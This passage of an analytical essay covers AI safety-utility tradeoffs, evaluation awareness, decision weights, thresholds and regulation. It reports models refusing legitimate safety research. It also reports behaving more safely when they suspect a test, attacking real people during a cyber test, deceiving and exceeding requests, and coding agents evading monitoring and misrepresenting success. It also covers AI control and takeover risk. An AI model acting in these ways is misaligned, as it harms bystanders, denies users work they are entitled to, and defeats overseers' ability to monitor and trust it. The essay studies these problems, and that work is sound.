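| SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint | 49.7 / 2.5 | 78.1 / 6.6 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

SafeLoRA produced a trade-off between safety and utility on Llama, improved both on the smaller Qwen model, and worsened both on the larger Qwen model. A general conclusion drawn from any one of these models would have been wrong for the other two.

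The Llama column also seems to show a very sharp bend. Going from ordinary LoRA to the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint loses about 0.2 points of accuracy per point of harmfulness removed, and going from there to the safest checkpoint loses about 27. But the second step removes only about a dozen harmful answers out of 1,840. The safest checkpoint was also chosen as the best of 20 (four training settings, five checkpoints each) on the same prompts used to compute its published score. On fresh prompts, the small safety gain might vanish, and the safest checkpoint would then be dominated and no longer on the frontier.

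On ARC, SafeLoRA cut the harmfulness score of Qwen-3-4B from 48.7% to below 6%, but it also made the answers more coherent. Some of the drop may therefore come from the judge making fewer mistakes.

### Two kinds of safety on one axis

A single safety score can combine harms that respond differently to the same training. Misuse is harm that people do with a model's help, while misalignment is the model acting against the intentions of its users or developers. The LessWrong writer simeon_c (2026) argues in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* that guarding against misuse can worsen misalignment.

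The argument starts from one incident, in which AI agents defied the writer's co-founder. To resist skilled and persistent attackers, a model needs a very strong aversion to forbidden subjects such as hacking. simeon_c thinks this aversion spreads to related subjects and makes the model suspicious of legitimate users, to the point of acting against them. The post recommends removing most cybersecurity safeguards and, for biology, keeping the external filters but removing the safeguards trained into the model.

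One incident can't establish this, and the post includes no comparison with a similar model that lacked the safeguards. simeon_c also points to the number of recent incidents in cybersecurity work, but agents in that work have hacking tools and targets, so they have more opportunities to do damage. Anthropic's four incidents fit the argument poorly because those models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, and they were too willing to attack.

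Some evidence suggests that caution can obstruct legitimate work. In a study for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models as research assistants in a simulated AI company (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. If safety were measured by counting refusals, this behaviour would count as safe, even though it would slow that research down.

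simeon_c proposes experiments that could settle the matter. Researchers could write prompts that range from close to cybersecurity to plainly unrelated, and measure how often a model acts against its user at each distance. simeon_c predicts a steep rise near the forbidden subject. Developers could also test models with weaker and stronger trained-in safeguards, each under filters ranging from none to very strict, to find out which kind of safeguard causes the problem, if either does.

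If the argument is right, combining misuse and alignment scores on one axis would hide the damage. Suppose stronger safeguards raise the misuse score from 90 to 97 and lower the alignment score from 95 to 88. The average stays at 92.5, so the safeguards appear to have had no effect on safety. If utility also fell, the new model would look dominated, even though it is the better choice for a developer who cares mostly about misuse. Plotting the two scores separately avoids this problem.

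### Models that suspect a test

Anyone who relies on a safety score from a test assumes that the model would behave about the same way in real use. In December 2026, AISI published evidence from its pre-release testing that this assumption is getting weaker. In 96% of runs of one alignment test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

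A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for a link between the two by examining the model's internal activity during its own audits. A judge model connected signs of test awareness to a specific choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much.

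A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rates of cheating were:

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
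| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 looks 23 points better than its predecessor without the line and 46 points better with it, so half of the apparent improvement in the second comparison depends on telling the models about the test. peralice did the work in a couple of days and measured this effect in only one environment, so it may not hold elsewhere.

The distortion can also make models look less safe. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's aim did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved scores in opposite directions. This fits peralice's result, because the line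 added in that experiment mentioned what the benchmark measured.

A model may also behave badly because it thinks nobody real will suffer. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

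Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

If awareness changed every model's safety score by the same amount, the curve would move sideways and keep its slope. The slope changes when awareness varies along the curve. Suppose two models in a sweep behave safely 95% of the time when they recognise a test. When they don't, the first behaves safely 70% of the time and the second 75%. If the first recognises 20% of tests and the second 90%, their measured scores are

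0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75 and 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93.

The safety gain looks like 18 points in testing but is 5 in real use. If the second model also has 9 points less utility, the measured exchange rate is 0.5 points of utility lost per point of safety gained, and the real rate is 1.8. Comparisons across released models have the same problem, because a more capable model may be better at spotting tests and so may seem safer than it is.

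A developer can check for this by running each model with and without a line stating the test's purpose, then plotting both curves. A large gap between them is a warning, but a small one proves little if the models recognise the test without that line.

Measuring behaviour in real use avoids the artificial setting of a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% and of misrepresenting success in another 2% or so. With that many sessions, the margin of error from sampling is only about 0.3 percentage points. But different models get different users and tasks, so a comparison is fair only if the developer assigns sessions to models at random. Developers also can't measure real use until after release, which is too late to choose a first operating point.

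## How the weight given to safety picks the operating point

A frontier shows which combinations of safety and utility a developer can reach. To choose among them, the developer also needs a weight w, which is how many points of utility one more point of safety is worth. The best operating point is then the model with the highest value of

V = U + wS.

On a frontier with diminishing returns to safety, this means adding safety until one more point would reduce utility by w points. If the developer sets w at 0.5, they would accept losing 0.3 points of utility for a point of safety, but not a whole point.

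The table shows the value V of each of the six invented models under four weights. Each column is a model, labelled with its safety score.

| Weight w | 60 | 75 | 85 | 91 | 94 | 95 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92 | 94 | 93 | 88.2 | 78.8 | 64 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 116.5 | 118.5 | 115.5 | 107 | 92.5 | 85 |
| 2 | 200 | 229 | 246 | 252 | 248 | 235 | 91 |
| 5 | 380 | 454 | 501 | 525 | 530 | 520 | 94 |

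Each model is the best choice over a range of weights. The model with a safety score of 85 is best for any w between 0.3 and 1, and the model with a score of 91 is best for any w between 1 and about 3.3. A developer therefore doesn't need a precise w, and two people whose values differ by a factor of three may still choose the same model.

In this example, each weight w picks the model trained with penalty strength λ = w. Developers usually train on a stand-in for the safety score, so they should use w to choose among the plotted results of a sweep instead of using it as λ.

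Comparing models one step at a time can miss the best one if the frontier has a dent. With w = 1.2 and the earlier models A (0, 10), B (4, 4) and C (10, 0), moving from A to B loses 1.5 points of utility per point of safety gained. A developer using this method therefore stops at A, which has a value of 10, even though C has a value of 12. Comparing V for every model avoids this mistake.

### How the shape affects the choice

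On a smooth frontier U = f(S), the best point satisfies f′(S) = −w. Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives

dS/dw = 1/|f″(S)|.

The more sharply the frontier curves, the less the choice depends on the weight. Three invented frontiers, each running from a safety score of 0 to 100, show the range:

- a smooth curve, U = 100 − S²/100
- a sharp bend, where each point of safety loses 0.1 points of utility up to S = 80 and 5 points after that
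- a straight line, where each point of safety loses 0.5 points of utility

| Weight w | Safety chosen, smooth curve | Safety chosen, sharp bend | Safety chosen, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 80 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

As the safety weight w changes, the operating point moves gradually along the smooth curve. On the curve with a bend, any w between 0.1 and 5 selects the bend. On the straight line, the operating point jumps from one end to the other as w passes 0.5.

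The jump causes little loss if the true weight is close to 0.5, because both ends are then almost equally good. With a true weight of 0.51, a developer who uses 0.49 loses one point of value. The jump causes a large loss if the developer's weight is badly wrong. If the true weight is 1 and the developer uses 0.4, the loss is 50 points of value on the straight line, compared with 9 on the smooth curve and none at the bend.

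HiRoute's sweep comes closest to a frontier with a sharp bend. Any positive weight on safety up to about 1.6 leads to the same setting, the last one before helpfulness dropped. The frontier for Plaut's tool-using agents is closer to a straight line. A developer who valued a point of safety at half a point of helpfulness would do no safety training on these agents, while one who valued it at somewhat more than a point would do as much as possible.

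### Where the weight comes from

One way to set w is to estimate the harm that an extra point of safety prevents:

w = (failures avoided per point of safety × cost per failure) / (value of one point of utility).

Suppose a model receives a million harmful requests a year, each one it answers does $20 of damage on average, and a point of utility is worth $100,000 a year. Raising the refusal rate on these requests by one percentage point prevents 10,000 harmful answers, or $200,000 of damage, so w = 2 and the best choice is the model with a safety score of 91. If each harmful answer did $5 of damage, w would be 0.5 and the best choice would be the model that scores 85. At $50, w would be 5 and the best choice would be the model that scores 94.

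This works tolerably well for common harms, where a developer can count failures and put a rough price on them. Rare catastrophes are much harder to price. Suppose that an answered request also has a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage:

| Chance of catastrophe per answered request | Expected cost per failure | w | Safety chosen | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
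| none | $20 | 2 | 91 | 70 |
| 1 in 100 billion | $30 | 3 | 91 | 70 |
| 1 in 10 billion | $120 | 12 | 94 | 60 |
| 1 in a billion | $1,020 | 102 | 95 | 45 |

Developers can't tell these rows apart by testing. Because n trials without a failure rule out only rates above about 3/n, a developer would have to answer 30 billion requests without a catastrophe to rule out a 1 in 10 billion chance of one per request. So developers have to rely on judgement to estimate the chance of catastrophe, the number that matters most for the choice.

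Averaging over the uncertainty doesn't help much, because the most pessimistic estimate dominates the average. If the three non-zero chances in the table seem equally likely, the expected cost per failure is about $390 and w is 39. At that weight the safest model scores best, at a loss of 35 of the original 80 points of utility. Someone who finds the 1-in-a-billion figure absurd will also find that choice absurd, and the evidence won't settle the disagreement.

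A single weight also assumes that each failure avoided is worth the same. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the benefit of a safer model depends on how likely someone is to cause it anyway, so the weight w changes along the curve.

### A weight or a fixed threshold

A developer who can't settle on w may prefer a fixed threshold, releasing only models that reach a minimum safety level.

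OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows traces of both rules. The company had planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. But OpenAI saw high levels of deception and found the model willing to go beyond the original request without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

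Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the delayed model "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds like a threshold. But *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) explains that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI needed to balance this capability against unauthorised behaviour, which sounds more like a weight.

The decision fits either rule. Suppose the new model had gained 8 points of utility over the old one and lost 5 points of safety. A developer with w = 2 would shelve it, since 8 − 10 is negative, and one with w = 1 would release it. A threshold can be more or less permissive than a weight. If the new model stayed above the threshold despite the loss, a developer using the threshold would release it, though one with w = 2 would not. If it fell below, a developer using the threshold would shelve it however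 much utility it gained, while one using a weight would release it if the gain were large enough.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, is closer to a threshold. It divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff, and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

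How well a model must behave on its own depends on the stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Models that staff use can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so their own behaviour matters more. A model that is acceptable in an isolated environment could therefore be unacceptable outside it.

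The required level of protection also rises with capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Reaching that level triggers a requirement for stronger safeguards. If C is the dangerous capability, the rule has the form

S ≥ s(C),

where s rises with C. A developer using weights would end up doing something similar, because each failure of a more capable model can do more damage, and so w is higher.

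The best argument for a threshold set in advance is that it is harder to bend under pressure than an estimate of w, and easier to check. A company that has just spent months on a model has a strong incentive to understate w, and few outsiders could prove its estimate wrong. A threshold can also put the burden of proof on the developer, so that uncertainty about a model's safety counts against going ahead. For example, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and ideally a full safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about the risk.

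But a threshold doesn't remove the need to decide how much weight to give safety. Among the six models, requiring a score of at least 90 selects the one with 91, which is the best choice only if w is between 1 and 3.3. A developer who sets that threshold is therefore acting as if w were in that range, even if they reject any such estimate. The implied weight also changes whenever the frontier moves. If a new technique made it possible to go from 91 to 94 by giving up one point of utility, a developer with a threshold of 90 would have no reason to use it.

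Thresholds also give unreliable results for models close to them, because sampling error will make a model that exactly meets the threshold fail the test about half the time.

Weights work better than thresholds when a developer has several products whose harms add up. Suppose two products both meet the same safety threshold, but the last point of safety reduced utility by 0.1 points on the first and 5 points on the second. If the products are used equally and their harms are equally serious, making the first a point safer and the second a point less safe would gain roughly 4.9 points of utility and leave total harm unchanged. A developer using the same weight for both products would make this trade, which a shared threshold rules out.

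A developer can combine the two rules by setting a threshold for catastrophic harms and using a weight, w, for ordinary harms once that threshold is met. The threshold then covers the harms for which w is least certain, but someone still has to decide which harms count as catastrophic.

### Better techniques or a larger safety budget

So far, the developer has chosen its own operating point. Someone outside the developer, or in a junior position inside it, can try to change that choice by improving the frontier or by moving the developer along it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* sets out this distinction. Redwood is a research organisation known for its work on AI control, which aims to prevent a catastrophe even if a model is working against its developer.

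In the post's model, a developer's safety budget is how much usefulness it is willing or able to sacrifice for safety. Better safety techniques push the frontier outward, so the same sacrifice yields more safety. A developer with a larger budget accepts a bigger sacrifice, up to not training or releasing a model whose risks it can't reduce.

The post gives two quite different motivations for thinking this way. The first is a reasonable developer in a hurry, which shares the reader's values and beliefs but must keep going, perhaps because a rival it considers dangerous is a year behind. The second is limited political will. Here the developer cares less than the reader about some risks, but the reader and like-minded people have some influence, for example because they work there and could threaten to quit. In that case, "usefulness" means whatever the developer wants, and "safety" means whatever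 the reader wants.

If each gain in progress is worth less to the hurried developer than the last, anything that makes it more capable will also lead it to devote more to safety. For example, a developer with a two-year lead can accept a longer delay than one with a two-month lead. Redwood Research adds that the effect is weaker than it sounds, because advances spread to competitors through products, new employees and hacking.

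When political will is limited, the model works best if the developer agrees to concessions up to a fixed total loss of usefulness and the people pushing for safety choose which ones. They will pick the measures that remove the most risk per unit of usefulness lost. The developer's staff are well placed to choose, since they know what to ask for and can see whether the developer keeps its word.

The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. Suppose one measure would remove 8 units of risk and another only 2, for the same loss of usefulness, but regulators can verify only the weaker one. A company trying to satisfy regulators will adopt the weaker measure. Enlarging its "safety budget" may then lead it to adopt more of the less effective measures. The post describes this situation as probably common, and recommends judging proposals partly by how easy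 they are to explain, verify and win support for. It also describes an advantage of control techniques, which outsiders can evaluate more reliably than alignment.

A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover would restore efficient choices, because a company would meet the cap in the least costly way. The post argues that such a law probably wouldn't work. It predicts that companies will impose a risk of around 10% or 20% a year, and that governments that believed this would do something far more drastic than argue over the exact percentage. If companies met the cap anyway, a faulty risk assessment would be the more likely explanation. This argument depends heavily on the 10–20% estimate, which many people would dispute, and it is weaker against thresholds for failures that a regulator can count.

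A larger safety budget can also increase the overall risk of catastrophe, so it isn't good in itself. In one of the post's definitions for the hurried developer, safety is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by the developer's own AI, and usefulness is the chance of avoiding one caused by other people. Someone who cares equally about both kinds of catastrophe gives safety a weight of exactly 1 relative to usefulness. That person should oppose a stricter setting if it lowers the risk from the developer's own AI by 0.1 percentage points but slows the developer down enough to raise the risk from others by 0.3 points.

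A perfectly reasonable developer would already have stopped where the two effects balance, so only better techniques could help. The case for a larger budget therefore depends on whether real companies accept too much risk from their own systems, for instance because they keep the profits while other people bear much of the harm. This is plausible today but not necessarily true. A developer that was slow to delegate defensive work to AI, for example, might be too cautious.

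### Who sets the weight, and how competition changes it

日本時事新聞 reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI can examine decisions at each stage, and that a safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

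If a point of safety is worth 5 points of utility to society, but the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, the developer's own weight w is 0.5. Among the six models, it will release the one with a safety score of 85, while society would prefer the one that scores 94.

Competition can lower the weight further. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2021 essay that settings which trade safety against capability are inevitable in artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). However good the safety method, somebody can still test less, give the system wider access, or ask people to approve fewer of its actions. Competition pushes developers to choose settings that favour capability. Every safety proposal has such a setting, so having one is no reason to reject a proposal. Developers also therefore need some way of restraining one another, whatever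 method they use.

A small example shows the pressure at work. Two developers can each choose from the six models, and both value a point of safety at w = 2. Each also gains 3 points of value for every point of utility by which it leads its rival, and loses 3 for every point by which it trails, because customers switch. Each therefore maximises

U + 2S + 3(U − U_rival).

The rival's utility is outside its control, so this is the same as maximising 4U + 2S, or U + 0.5S. The effective weight on safety has fallen from 2 to 0.5.

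If both developers release the model with a safety score of 91, each gets 252. A developer that switches to 85 while its rival stays at 91 gets 264 and leaves the rival with 234. So both switch, neither gains a lead, and each ends up with 246, which is worse by their own standards than where they started. An enforceable minimum safety score of 91 would help both.

The example assumes that customers reward usefulness and not safety, and that neither developer can make a binding promise. If customers also left the less safe product, w would rise again. The pressure also has less effect at a sharp bend, where a wide range of weights selects the same model. Still, OpenAI takes the problem seriously in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls for joint action by leading developers together with government measures that change their incentives. OpenAI also says it will press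 for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

### When developers spend safety gains on performance

Better safety techniques don't always make the world safer, because a developer may use them to release something more powerful. Economists call this risk compensation. Suppose a developer chooses a level of performance p, the risk of disaster is p/s, where s is the quality of its safety techniques, and a disaster costs it H. It maximises

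v(p) − Hp/s,

where v(p) is the benefit of performance. At the best choice, v′(p) = H/s. The effect of better techniques depends entirely on how quickly the benefits of performance diminish:

| Benefit v(p) | Performance chosen | Resulting risk | Effect on risk of doubling s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2√p | (s/H)² | s/H² | doubles |
| log p | s/H | 1/H | none |
| −1/p | √(s/H) | 1/√(sH) | falls by 29% |

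In the middle row, the developer uses the whole improvement to raise performance. In the top row, it raises performance by more than the improvement can offset, so risk goes up. Some of the gain remains as safety only when further performance soon adds little value.

These results assume that risk is proportional to performance and that nothing else limits how far the developer can go. If the developer has already reached the limit of what its models can do, all further improvements in technique reduce risk. Whether better techniques reduce risk depends on the developer's decision rule as well. A developer with a fixed threshold will also turn them into performance, since it has no reason to be safer than the threshold requires. In Redwood's model, by contrast, a developer that keeps sacrificing the same amount of usefulness gets all of the improvement as safety.

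### Weak rules that backfire

A legal minimum can solve the problem of competing developers, but a badly placed one can lower safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a case in which one company creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it, for instance for hospitals. The creator first invests in performance and safety. The specialist then adds to both and sells the product, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the creator, the specialist or both.

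A simplified version with only safety shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose revenue equals the final level of safety, each company gets half, and each pays the square of the safety it adds.

| Minimum safety level | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
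| 0.5 for the creator, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, each company adds 0.25, and the product already exceeds the proposed minimum of 0.4. Once the minimum is law, the creator can choose to add nothing, knowing the specialist must make up the difference. The creator saves its costs and still collects half the revenue, so its profit rises slightly. The specialist's profit collapses, and the product is less safe than before.

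Each company would like the other to contribute more, but neither has a reason to go first. In the last row, the law requires a high enough level from both, so safety doubles and both profits rise, just as the minimum of 91 helped both developers in the earlier example.

Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak safety minimum backfires whenever costs are quadratic and the companies would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. A minimum can backfire only if it is no higher than the safety level the market would have reached without it, and never if the rule targets the creator alone. The proof covers all cases where investing in performance makes safety cheaper or leaves its cost unchanged. If investing in performance makes safety more expensive, the proof holds only up to a certain strength of conflict between the two.

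The model also assumes that the specialist can only add to the creator's safety work, but fine-tuning on harmless data often makes an AI system less safe. Even a low safety requirement for specialists might therefore help, by stopping them from undoing the creator's work. A requirement for the creator alone can't backfire in the model, but it wouldn't give this protection.
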